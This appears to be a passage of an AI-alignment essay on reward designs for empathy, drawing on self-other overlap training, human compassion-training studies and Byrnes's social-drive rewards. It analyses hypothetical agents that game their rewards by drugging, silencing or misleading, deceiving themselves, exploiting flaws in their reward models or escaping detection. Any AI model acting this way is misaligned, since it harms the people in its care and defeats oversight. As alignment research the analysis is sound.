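Many tasks require a model to distinguish itself from other people, and overlap training could make this harder. Carauleanu and colleagues respond that they changed only one layer in each language model and used prompts tied to one kind of task. In the game, they added a term that penalized the blue agent for moving differently from before, and they expect larger language-model experiments to need something similar.

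One test for this problem is a story called "Perspectives", in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time after training, while CalmeRys fell from 100% to 95.2%. CalmeRys's activations had also converged most clearly. The average difference between its activations on self and other prompts, measured across the network, fell by almost half, from 0.593 to 0.315, while Mistral's fell by about a quarter. One model isn't enough to establish a pattern, but this result is what one would expect if more overlap eventually made a model worse at distinguishing itself from others.

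The two ideas need not conflict, because they can apply to different parts of a representation. "I am in pain" and "Bob is in pain" describe the same feeling in different people. An assistant could represent the pain the same way in both cases, so that Bob's counts as much as its own would, and still keep track of whose it is. The extreme altruists' overlap was in responses to pain, while the supramarginal gyrus seems to help identify whose feeling it is.

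Lo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, found signs of both effects in the same people. Their 52 participants listened to an interview with Lin, a student who had lost both parents and given up becoming a pilot to support two younger siblings. Half of the instructions asked listeners to imagine Lin's feelings and half asked them to stay objective. Participants then learned to match shapes with the labels "self", "Lin" and "host" (the interviewer), and judged as quickly as they could whether a shape and label belonged together.

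People usually respond differently to the shape that stands for themselves. This self-preference should shrink if empathy merges self and other, and grow if empathy separates them. The high-empathy group told the shapes apart more accurately overall, and a late component of their brain response differed more between self and Lin. But they were also less biased toward saying "yes" to their own shape. Lo and colleagues conclude that empathy may help people distinguish self from other more clearly while making them apply more equal standards to each.

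The evidence is tentative. The high-empathy group also felt more positive, apparently because Lin's courage inspired them, and the reduced bias applied to the host as much as to Lin. But a designer would want this combination of knowing clearly whose state is whose and showing little favoritism in weighing them.

The overlap loss does not separate how bad a state is from whose it is. It reaches zero only when the activations for "I" and "Bob" are identical, including any that record the owner. The distinction survived because Carauleanu and colleagues stopped training while the loss was still well above zero. A designer could instead apply the loss only to the part of the network that represents how bad a state is, and test separately whether the model assigns each state to the right person. In a test modeled on Silani's, the assistant would have a good or bad experience of its own, such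 as success or failure at a task, and would then judge how a patient feels whose day had gone the other way.

No AI system trained specifically to keep its own states distinct from other people's appears to have been published. The nearest design builds the separation in by hand. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, give each agent one model of itself and another of its partner, with the same structure but different settings. A number λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the partner's expected payoff counts:

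value of an action = (1 − λ) · (own payoff) + λ · (partner's payoff)

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With λ at 0, agents that had learned to predict their partners still mostly defected. When both had a high enough λ, they kept cooperating. As in Yoshida and Man's cognitive condition, information about the partner was not enough without a weight on the partner's payoff.

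The experiment also showed that less concerned agents could systematically exploit strongly concerned ones. In a single round against a defector, cooperating is worth 5λ to the agent and defecting is worth 1, so any λ above 0.2 favors cooperation, even though the agent gets nothing and its partner gets 5.

### Whether concern for others comes free

In Albarracin's agents, the researchers set the necessary weight on the other's welfare. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that this weight can arise by itself in agents rewarded only for their own welfare.

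He argues that because an animal experiences reward in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face, its brain has to learn a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. The brain describes situations in an internal code. A code that kept everything about oneself completely separate from everything about others would need two versions of each concept, and so at least twice as much storage and experience. An efficient brain therefore uses much of the same code for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain". A reward model that has learned to predict something bad from the first will also predict something bad from the second.

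The essay *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* compares confusing other people's emotions with one's own to a program writing both to "the same memory address."

If Millidge is right, empathy should be strongest toward those most like oneself, and people do empathize more with their own group and with closely related species. He also expects some empathy in nearly all mammals and cites rats that refused to press a lever for food when doing so shocked another rat. An AI with a learned reward model might develop concern for people in the same way, helped by its training on human text. Millidge adds that it might not, because a program spread across a data center has little in common with a creature that has one small body and cannot be copied.

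Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that such concern would not last. A child who loves tofu may like feta at first sight because the two look alike, but that changes once the child tastes it. Similarly, a baby who likes being hugged might briefly feel good about seeing someone else hugged, but watching a hug does not feel like being hugged, and the reward model learns the difference.

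The standard learning rule shows how fast this can happen. After each experience, the reward model moves its prediction V toward the reward r it actually received:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Suppose the baby's reward model initially predicts 5 for somebody else's hug, the actual reward is 0 and α is 0.1. The prediction falls to 1.7 after ten such hugs and to 0.2 after thirty.

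Byrnes accepts that thinking about one's own happiness and about a friend's will always use some of the same neurons. Learning preserves this overlap because it is useful for understanding the world. But learning removes the shared motivation unless some specific mechanism prevents this, and he thinks evolution must have provided such a mechanism.

In the discussion under the essay, a reader suggested that very social animals may need no special mechanism, because their young depend on others and so others' well-being predicts their own. Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. Driving a car was wrong for him throughout his childhood, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. The reader replied that being nice to people, unlike not driving, brings benefits in almost every environment, so people are right to keep expecting something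 good from it. Even if the reader is right about people, the patient in the running example is still at risk, because kindness that depends on its benefits will end when something else is more rewarding.

Byrnes's objection applies to overlap training too. The blue agent was trained with the overlap loss for as long as it was rewarded for deception. By his argument, the agent would learn to deceive again if training continued with the reward alone. This is less likely to happen to a language model that gets no further training after the overlap loss, but developers often train a model in several stages, and any later stage that rewards the model for its own success could undo the overlap.

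### A reward that closed eyes do not switch off

Concern lasts only if the reward keeps responding to the other person. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how the brain might do this when the person is out of sight.

A big spider nearby is dangerous whether or not one is looking at it. Evolution could build a reflex that recognizes a spider in view and produces a negative reward, but not one that directly detects an unseen spider, because nothing on the retina corresponds to it. The two situations are linked only by the many concepts they share.

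Suppose the brain uses this link only to predict rewards. Someone who sees the spider and then closes their eyes will at first still expect something bad, because the situation resembles the earlier one. But the reflex no longer fires, so there is no negative reward. The learning rule above corrects the prediction, and the person learns to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

The brain could use the same link earlier, in the process that produces the reward. A predictor would learn which thoughts go with a visible spider, and its output would trigger the negative reward. A person with closed eyes would then get that reward just from knowing that the spider is still there. Because the expected reward still arrives, the person would keep avoiding unseen spiders. Byrnes calls this generalization upstream of the reward. He thinks it explains why a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think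 about even when the friend is far away, although his account of the brain circuits involved is a hypothesis.

Designers could build the assistant's reward on the same principle. They would train a predictor on moments when the patient is in view and someone has established how the patient feels. The predictor would take as input the assistant's full internal description of the situation, including its memories, and its estimate of the patient's distress would go into the reward. The designers would also have to control when the predictor learns. If it kept learning while the camera was off and treated silence as evidence of comfort, it would learn to predict that patients feel fine whenever nobody is watching, and the original problem would return.

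If this works and the assistant's beliefs are accurate, believed distress equals the amount by which the person's felt affect is below zero. The reward is

belief reward = − (believed felt distress) − (cost)

| Action | Believed felt distress | Cost | Belief reward | Earlier score, for perceived distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 1 | 3 | -4 | -4 |
| Look away | 10 | 0 | -10 | 0 |
| Hush the person | 10 | 1 | -11 | -1 |
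| Drug them | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Mislead the assessor | 10 | 2 | -12 | -12 |

Looking away has fallen from the best score to 6 points below helping, because the assistant knows that the patient is still in pain. Hushing the patient has fallen just as far, because the assistant knows why the complaints stopped. No one has to keep the camera from being switched off or forbid scolding to get these results.

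But drugging the person now scores highest, 3 points above helping. The assistant correctly believes that the person feels wonderful, and the reward doesn't depend on the spreading infection. According to Byrnes, human sympathy likewise gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, though other motives usually stop them.

If the reward depended on the assistant's belief about the person's condition instead of their feelings, helping would come first again. But nobody can measure the coming month in advance, so the predictor would have no examples to learn from until the month was over.

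### Whether the assistant could fool itself

A reward based on beliefs also gives the assistant a new way to raise its score, which is to change its beliefs. If it became convinced that the patient was comfortable, believed distress would be 0 with no other penalty, and the resulting score of 0 would be higher than that of any action in the table.

Byrnes thinks people constantly avoid the unpleasant feeling of noticing that someone is suffering. They turn their attention elsewhere, come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or find reasons to think the sufferer is doing fine. Since ignoring a suffering friend removes the feeling, he finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention. He explains this partly by their enjoyment of thinking of themselves as compassionate and partly by anxiety, which forces their attention back to the problem.

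An assistant with well-calibrated beliefs would have no such reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the patient is in the next room, with a 10% chance of being in pain at 10 units of distress and a 90% chance of being comfortable. If the assistant doesn't check, its expected distress is 1, so it scores -1. If it checks, and checking carries no penalty, it finds the patient in pain one time in ten and scores -4 after helping. Otherwise it scores 0, so its average is -0.4, which is better than not checking. Under the original distress reward, not checking would have scored 0, so the assistant would have done better by not checking.

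This advantage depends on the assistant assigning the correct 10% to a patient it cannot see. If it assumes that everyone is comfortable until it learns otherwise, not checking scores 0 under the belief reward too. If one training process adjusts the entire network to increase reward, it will also change the part that estimates distress, most easily by lowering the estimate. Designers can prevent this by training the estimate only for accuracy and blocking the reward from altering it, much as Yoshida and Man trained their decoder only to reconstruct energy levels.

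The assistant would still choose what evidence the estimator gets. It could ask how the patient feels only in the hour after a painkiller, or read the patient's cheerful messages to relatives but not those to the doctor. An ideal reasoner would account for this selection, but a neural network trained on ordinary conversations may not. The assistant could learn this habit by accident, just as it could learn to look away.

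Carauleanu and colleagues consider self-deception a possible problem for overlap training too, and reply that false beliefs may harm a model's performance. This is true of beliefs the model needs for other tasks. An assistant that also orders the patient's medicine and answers the doctor's questions would make serious mistakes if it misjudged the infection. But believing that someone is less lonely, or in slightly less pain, than they are may never interfere with other tasks. Small, convenient errors like these are the hardest to correct by training for performance, and a capable optimizer could collect reward from them as long as nobody compared its beliefs with the patient's own account.

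## Compassion training in people

Most of the rewards described so far penalize an agent while somebody suffers, and the agent can try to escape the penalty without helping. Compassion seems to give people a different incentive, because they can feel warmth toward someone in pain while still paying attention to the pain. An agent with a similar reward would gain something by staying with the person, so it might have less reason to look away.

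The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues in Zurich and Leipzig. They taught volunteers to feel compassion and measured how the volunteers' reactions to suffering changed.

### Warmth alongside distress

*Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013) compared 28 women who trained in compassion with 30 who trained their memory. The compassion group took a six-hour course in loving-kindness meditation, followed by evening classes and practice at home. They pictured someone they loved, such as a child, and tried to strengthen their feelings of warmth and care. They then extended these feelings to themselves, to a person in difficulty and eventually to strangers. The memory group followed a similar timetable but learned to remember lists by placing each item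 along an imagined route through Zurich. They also used vivid mental images and enjoyed their course, which made them a reasonable comparison.

Before and after training, the women lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 silent clips of 10 to 18 seconds each. Half the clips showed people in distress and half showed everyday activities. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, their positive feelings and their negative feelings from 0 to 10.

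The researchers expected compassion training to raise positive feelings and lower negative ones. The trained women's positive feelings rose for both kinds of clip, but their negative feelings stayed the same. Neither changed in the memory group. Klimecki and Singer (2017), in *The Compassionate Brain*, see the unchanged negative feelings as a sign that compassionate people stay engaged with suffering.

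At the second session, the researchers encouraged the women to use what they had learned, so the ratings show what the women could feel when they tried. The women had also just spent days practicing kindness and could guess which answers the researchers hoped for. The clips came from news archives and documentaries, so the women could not help the people in them.

### Empathy first, compassion second

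The group's next study, *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), began with empathy training, which made people feel worse. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* lists 25 women in the training group and 28 in a memory group, without random assignment. For about a week, the training group imagined other people and tried to feel their suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". They then spent another week on compassion training, which now included kindness toward people who were suffering. Everyone did the video task before training and after each week.

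Empathy training increased negative feelings, even when the women watched everyday scenes. It also increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, two regions that respond when people see others in pain. After compassion training, negative feelings returned to their original level and positive feelings rose. Activity increased in a separate network that included the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers often link to reward and affection.

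Putting the compassion training second let the researchers test whether compassion can undo the effects of sharing too much pain. In the 2013 study, nothing had raised negative feelings before the compassion training. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, traces empathic distress to a blurred distinction between self and other, which is roughly what the first week's exercises encouraged. Since the same women did both trainings, differences between people cannot explain the contrast between the two weeks.

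The fixed order also meant that the women started practicing compassion just as they stopped practicing how to share pain, and stopping may have been enough to bring their negative feelings back down. The memory group shows that the drop did not come from watching a third set of clips. To rule out the effect of stopping, the researchers would have needed a group that did the empathy training and then something unrelated. The rise in positive feelings is better established, because the 2013 study found it without any empathy training beforehand.

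### Helping strangers in a game

The video studies measured feelings. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011) designed the Zurich Prosocial Game to test whether training also changes what people do. The player moves a figure through a maze toward a treasure worth 0.50 Swiss francs before time runs out. Gates fall across the path, and the player opens them with keys of the right color. A second figure, which a stranger at another research institute supposedly controls, follows a separate path to its own treasure. If the stranger runs out of keys, the player can use one of hers to free the figure.

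Across rounds, the researchers varied whether the stranger had already helped the player, whether giving away a key carried a 25% risk that the player would need it herself (an expected loss of about 0.12 francs), and whether the trapped figure cried and sweated. The instructions described a treasure hunt and never said that the purpose was to help. This should have reduced demand effects, the tendency of participants to do what they think the researchers want.

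Leiberg and her colleagues compared 27 women who had compassion training with 32 who had memory training. These were apparently largely the same women as in the 2013 study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Two to five days after the training, only the compassion group helped more than before. General mood had improved in both groups, so better mood doesn't explain the extra help.

The result is fragile. The increase in the compassion group had a p-value of 0.04 in a one-sided test, which would be about 0.08 in the usual two-sided test. Women joined whichever group had a free slot that suited their schedule, instead of joining one at random. Training also had no effect on the dictator game, in which a person divides money with somebody who has none. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people share in the dictator game because they think it is fair, while compassion training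 affects help that comes from feeling, but they add that they did not design the study to test this.

Players of the game could also only open a trapped figure's gate or leave it shut. Like the food-sharing experiments with simulated agents, the game therefore cannot show what a helper does when there are easier ways to make the crying stop. The supposed stranger did not exist, so the researchers measured players' willingness to give up keys, but no real person benefited.

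### Larger studies and other kinds of training

The ReSource project tested these ideas with 332 people over nine months. Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) report its results on behavior in *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*. One three-month module trained attention, another trained care and compassion, and a third trained people to understand their own and others' thoughts. Two groups completed all three modules in different orders, another did only the compassion module, and 90 people took the tests without any training.

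The researchers combined several tests into one score for altruistic behavior, including the Zurich game, the dictator game, real donations and hypothetical choices about sharing. Only the compassion module raised this score, and none of the modules changed people's willingness to pay to punish unfairness. Altruism rose reliably over time in two of the three trained groups, but not in the third, which was one of the groups that completed all three modules.

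Participants also described themselves as more helpful after every module, including the one on attention, but these descriptions were unrelated to changes in their behavior. If an AI system described itself as more caring after training, that would be no better evidence that its behavior had changed.

Many of these tests use money, which makes the results harder to interpret, because somebody who has lost interest in money will give more of it away without caring more about anybody. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises the question of whether meditation makes people care more about others or less about money. Two findings count against the second explanation. If training made money matter less, Leiberg's participants should have become more generous in the dictator game too, and ReSource's attention module should have raised altruistic behavior, but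 neither happened.

*The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* compares compassion with relief from one's own distress more directly. Participants trained for two weeks in either compassion or reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting event in a way that makes it less upsetting. They then saw one player treat another unfairly and could spend their own money to make up for it. The compassion group spent an average of $1.14 and the reappraisal group $0.61. This fits Batson's finding that distressed people help less when they can easily leave the situation. But only 30 people took part, and a comparison between two trained groups cannot show whether compassion training made people more generous or reappraisal training made them less so.

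Mindfulness training may also increase compassion. In a waiting-room experiment that Klimecki and Singer describe, people who had trained in either compassion or mindfulness were more likely to offer their seat to a person on crutches. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomized trial of training by app, found small increases in compassion for others after both mindfulness and partner exercises. According to the same paper, earlier reviews and meta-analyses found that such training often makes people kinder to themselves but has less consistent effects on compassion for others.

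### Expectations and brain regions

A memory course is a weak control for expectations, because people don't expect it to make them more compassionate. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) therefore included a placebo group. The researchers randomly assigned 57 people to three groups for four weeks. Every day, all three groups listened to a short true story about someone who was suffering. The first group also meditated on compassion with an app. The second also used a nasal spray of salt water, which the researchers told them contained oxytocin, a hormone that would increase compassion. The third only listened to the stories.

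Before and after the four weeks, participants could donate part of their earnings to charities that help the people in such stories. Donations in the meditation group did not change reliably, while those in the listening group fell, leaving a difference of about $8 between the groups. The meditation group's advantage over the placebo group was about $6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from -$2 to $14. Meditation increased feelings such as tenderness more than the placebo did.

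The brain results followed the same pattern. Meditation raised activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex compared with listening, even though the researchers had asked participants not to meditate in the scanner. The difference from the placebo appeared only at a looser statistical threshold. Ashar and colleagues conclude that expectations explain part of the effect. They calculate that a reliable comparison with the placebo would need about 45 people per group, more than twice as many as they had. By that standard, the studies from Singer's lab that had 25 to 30 women per group were also small.

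Even a reliable change in brain activity would be hard to interpret. Inferring what people feel from which brain regions are active, known as reverse inference, is risky because most regions take part in many states. The regions that became more active after compassion training also respond to food, money and attractive faces. The separation between an empathy network and a compassion network is also uncertain. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering of Self* describes a meta-analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies of compassion. It found consistent activity in the anterior insula and nearby cingulate cortex, which the 2014 study had linked to empathy for pain, but not in the orbitofrontal cortex. This may be because few of the studies used loving-kindness meditation.

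Even if a brain region does signal reward, its activity does not show what the reward is for, which is a further difficulty for reward design. The region might respond to the other person's improvement or to one's own kind intentions. One woman in the 2013 study described "the wonderful, fulfilling feeling to wish others well", and a person can have that feeling without doing anything.

### A reward for feeling warm

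The effect of such a feeling on the assistant from the first section is easy to calculate. Suppose the assistant earns 5 points for attending warmly to the patient, whatever happens to the patient afterwards. It still loses points for the distress it perceives, multiplied by a weight n, and for the cost of its action:

warmth reward = (5 if attending) − n · (perceived distress) − (cost)

When n is 1, the assistant is as averse to distress as it was under the original reward, but it also has warmth, much like the women after the 2013 training. When n is 0, warmth has completely replaced the aversion to distress. One option in the table is to sit with the patient and do nothing else.

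| Action | Warmth | Perceived distress | Cost | Reward, n = 1 | Reward, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sit and listen | 5 | 10 | 0 | -5 | 5 |
| Look away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hush the person | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Drug them | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mislead the assessor | 5 | 10 | 2 | -7 | 3 |

If the reward still penalizes distress, also rewarding warmth makes helping score higher than looking away, which is the improvement the training studies suggest. But silencing or sedating the patient still scores highest, because the reward for warmth can be just as high in those cases.

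If perceived distress has no weight in the reward, the highest-scoring action is to sit beside the patient feeling kind while the infection spreads. Helping scores lower than everything except looking away. The warmth bonus gives the assistant a reason to stay but not to help, and increasing it would not change this, because helping and sitting still earn the same bonus. Helping removes 9 units of perceived distress but subtracts 3 from the reward, so it beats sitting still only if n, the weight on perceived distress, is above one third.

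If designers gave the bonus only while the patient was suffering, the assistant would have a reason to prolong the infection. The women in the 2013 study also felt warmer toward people going about their everyday lives, so their warmth did not depend on anyone's suffering.

Compassion training can also reduce distress in people. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *research update 38* (2022) summarizes a ReSource imaging study in which only the compassion module reduced negative feelings in response to pictures of human suffering. The compassion module was also the one that raised altruistic behavior in ReSource. If people worked like the formula, the reduction in negative feelings would have made them more willing to watch without helping.

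People therefore seem to have a motive for helping besides their own feelings while they watch. This is most likely the wish for the other person to fare better, which is part of the definition of compassion. The ratings in the video task covered empathy and positive and negative feelings, but not this wish, so a reward built from those ratings would leave it out. To include it, a designer would have to make the reward depend on how the other person is doing.

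## Rewarding an AI for other people's happiness: Byrnes's Sympathy Reward

People may already have a reward for other people's happiness. Steven Byrnes, who argued above that concern for others does not last by default, treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function. Pain counts as bad, eating when hungry counts as good, and some of the dozens of other terms depend on how other people feel. He thinks these social terms explain much of human kindness, and asks what would happen if programmers gave an AI something similar.

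*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) is about an AI that does not exist yet. It assumes that somebody has worked out how the human cortex learns and has built a powerful machine that learns the same way. The machine is indifferent to people, and its programmers want advice on a better reward function. Byrnes starts from the human reward function because people sometimes turn out kind, but he would not copy all of it, because people can also turn out bloodthirsty and hungry for status.

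### Four social rewards

*Social drives 1* sorts the social terms by whether the observer's brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that person is thinking about the observer at the time. "Friend" here includes people the observer admires.

| The brain treats the other person as | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the observer |
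|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good and their pleasure feels bad | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Byrnes hypothesizes that a single circuit deep in the brain produces all four rewards. Even if something else produces them in people, a designer can still use the four as a list of options.

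Byrnes would leave Schadenfreude and Provocation Reward out of an AI. The simplest way is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend", so that nobody's suffering counts as good. He argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and some planning are enough.

Byrnes is less sure whether removing spite entirely would have a side effect. In his theory, people understand what someone else feels by briefly simulating the feeling, so an AI without spite might simulate spiteful people badly. He therefore leaves open giving the AI a very small amount of spite, or spite only during training. One reader of the essay suspected that the two halves of the table come from the same processes, and that a more capable system would tend to restore the missing half. Neither Byrnes nor the reader has evidence from a working system.

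### Five ways for sympathy not to fire

Byrnes lists five ways people can escape the unpleasant thought of a friend's suffering without helping. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer at all, or may look at the sufferer without registering a person, for example by staring at an injury instead of the face. If the observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, the reward changes sign, so the suffering feels good. If the sufferer seems unimportant, sympathy weakens. Byrnes thinks that sympathy scales with the jolt of bodily arousal people feel on noticing someone, and that the jolt is small when little seems to be at stake. The observer may also believe that the sufferer is doing fine.

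An AI could take any of the five routes without deciding to be callous. If thoughts themselves can bring reward or displeasure, a mind will drift toward less unpleasant thoughts, as people do when they reason their way to a conclusion they like. Byrnes calls this motivated reasoning, and it can lead the AI to whichever route is easiest at the time.

Pride in being compassionate and the pull of anxiety work against this drift. Byrnes suggests that love does too, as does a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them. He would copy this last drive by making it at least somewhat rewarding in itself for the AI to pay attention to people.

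Programmers could block some of the five routes more firmly than evolution did. They could fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend," so that the AI treats no one as an enemy, and give everyone the same importance instead of letting it depend on arousal. To decide who counts as a person, Byrnes would use ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and speech, which would have to avoid both missing people and counting teddy bears as people. He would tune them to people and not to animals, reasoning that most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice, and that an AI that cared about people would act on that preference.

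No detector can determine whether somebody is doing well, though, so it is still possible to believe wrongly that a sufferer is fine. Sympathy can also go wrong even when there is no motive to avoid feeling it. People often assume that others like what they like, so they may push a friend into a situation that they would enjoy but the friend would not. And once an AI's behavior depends on how people seem to feel, people have a reason to exaggerate their misery to get what they want from it.

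### Scoring happiness and company

The assistant from the first section can have a simple version of this reward. It earns the patient's affect as it perceives it, whether positive or negative, plus 5 points for attending to the patient, minus the cost of what it does:

affiliation reward = (perceived affect) + (5 if attending) − (cost)

| Action | Perceived affect | Attention | Cost | Affiliation reward |
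|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | -1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Look away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hush the person | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Drug them | +10 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Mislead the assessor | -10 | 5 | 2 | -7 |

Helping scores higher than looking away, as it did under the warmth reward in the previous section, though here only by one point. Without the 5 points for attention, helping would score -4 and looking away would score higher, so the drive to attend to people does what Byrnes wants from it. But the drive doesn't direct attention to the people who need it. If a cheerful neighbor with an affect of +5 were next door, the assistant could score 10 by sitting with the neighbor and forgetting the patient.

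Drugging scores 10 points higher than hushing, the runner-up, and 13 higher than helping. The warmth reward, with perceived distress at full weight, gave the same scores for every action except drugging, which scored 4. Only the drugged patient ever looks better than neutral, so counting happiness as well as the absence of distress changes only the score for drugging and makes it far more attractive.

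Byrnes's version of sympathy depends on what the agent believes as well as what it sees, because of the upstream generalization described earlier. If the assistant believed the truth about the patient's feelings, looking away would fall to -10 and hushing to -6, both well below helping. Drugging would stay at 14, because the patient really does feel wonderful.

Adjusting the weights doesn't help either. If affect counts k times as much, helping earns 2 − k and drugging earns 4 + 10k, so drugging wins for every k from zero upward. Treating the infection and then giving the drug would earn 11, less than the drug alone, because the treatment loses 3 points and cannot make a patient already in bliss feel any better. An assistant that planned years ahead might still cure the infection, since a dead patient feels no pleasure, but it would do so to prolong the bliss.

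### Forced bliss

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the same problem on a larger scale. By itself, Sympathy Reward produces a wish for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, however this comes about. Byrnes expects that a superintelligent AI with only this wish would force everyone onto heroin drips, or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", a hypothetical material that does nothing but experience pleasure. He admits there are worse futures, but he wants people to be able to keep living ordinary lives if they choose, and he thinks nearly everybody would agree.

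Human sympathy can motivate similar actions. Byrnes mentions the motive to put unhappy people, against their wishes, into experience machines that would give them a pleasant simulated life, and the lobotomies that doctors once performed. Sympathy can also lead someone to make a friend feel better now but leave them worse off later, as the drug does to the patient.

Byrnes had made a similar argument about a more concrete design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has described an AI that plans its actions to minimize a fixed "intrinsic cost". Among other things, this cost would make human company, praise and joy pleasant for the AI and human pain unpleasant. LeCun gave few details, so in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes filled in the rest with his own guesses.

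Human raters watch video from a robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. The programmers combine the scores, with pain counting negatively, and train a neural network to predict the combined score for any frame. They then freeze this network and use it as part of the robot's reward.

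Byrnes imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin until, in their delirium, they keep thanking it. This outcome would score highest on every desirable item and lowest on pain. He doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily want this, since he doesn't seek out heroin himself even though it would presumably be very rewarding. Turner made the same point about reward in general. But Turner's defense is weakest for systems that search for plans with a low predicted cost, as LeCun's design does.

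A planner like this would also search for mistakes in its own reward. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the part of the AI that predicts how future plans will score has to judge plans nobody has tried. If either one scores something too highly, the planner will favor plans that exploit the error. In one of Byrnes's examples, the AI gets reward from watching films of happy people, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd visual textures raise the score enormously. It would then no longer need happy people to get its reward, and they would be an obstacle if they tried to switch the film off.

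### Approval and pride

Byrnes thinks that in people, Approval Reward counteracts the urge to force bliss on others. Its most direct effect is a wish to be liked, which would not protect the patient, because the people on heroin drips praise the robot. If the assistant got another 5 points whenever the patient thanked it, a grateful patient on the drug would raise the score for drugging to 19.

The protection would have to come from pride. People can feel approval just by imagining it, so they come to enjoy being the kind of person their friends and heroes would admire, even when nobody is watching. Someone who takes pride in respecting other people's choices will not secretly drug a friend, however happy the drug would make the friend. Pride concerns how the person acts now as well as what results, so it can rule out a method that sympathy alone would favor.

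Byrnes isn't sure that pride would work in an AI much more powerful than the people around it, and he presents both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that good behavior depends on a chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans that nobody could conceivably discover, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it and alter their brains to make them capable of adoring it even more.

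The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. Byrnes himself wants to protect his self-image as honest and correct, and his honesty doesn't look like fear of exposure. He dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident that he's right.

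The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real people, and that those with unchecked power or no company often start to behave badly or irrationally. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view had a great deal of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. The argument rests mainly on one man's introspection, which he says may not be typical, and on the example of one politician. Neither is close to the case of an AI that no human could ever catch misbehaving.

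### Where the pride comes from

Byrnes describes two ways of acquiring a virtue, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" pathway, Bob admires people who love wine and wants them to admire him. In the "desire-first" pathway, he loves wine first, then comes to admire others who share his taste, and so starts to take pride in it.

Byrnes distrusts the person-first pathway for AI. Programmers could choose whose approval the AI seeks, but not how it gets that approval. Every occasion the AI learns from would involve the person's approval, but only some would involve honesty. Learning to seem honest is therefore easier than learning to be honest, and the AI may end up willing to lie for praise.

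Byrnes's main example of the desire-first pathway is honesty. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Compassion could develop similarly. Everybody learns to like compassionate people, because they help when one is in trouble, and this liking turns into pride in being compassionate oneself. This explanation works less well for a powerful AI than for a child, because an AI that never needs help has little reason to learn that compassion is valuable.

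People also judge compassion mostly by how someone behaves near a person in need, according to *Social drives 1*. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, nobody learns anything about her sympathy. If she is with him and leaves the problem half solved, people blame her, even if she made things better. But they give her credit if she visibly tries as hard as she can and weeps that she couldn't do more. An agent that learned its pride from these judgments could learn to avoid people in trouble, or to make a show of compassion when it couldn't avoid them.

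### Whether sympathy wins in the end

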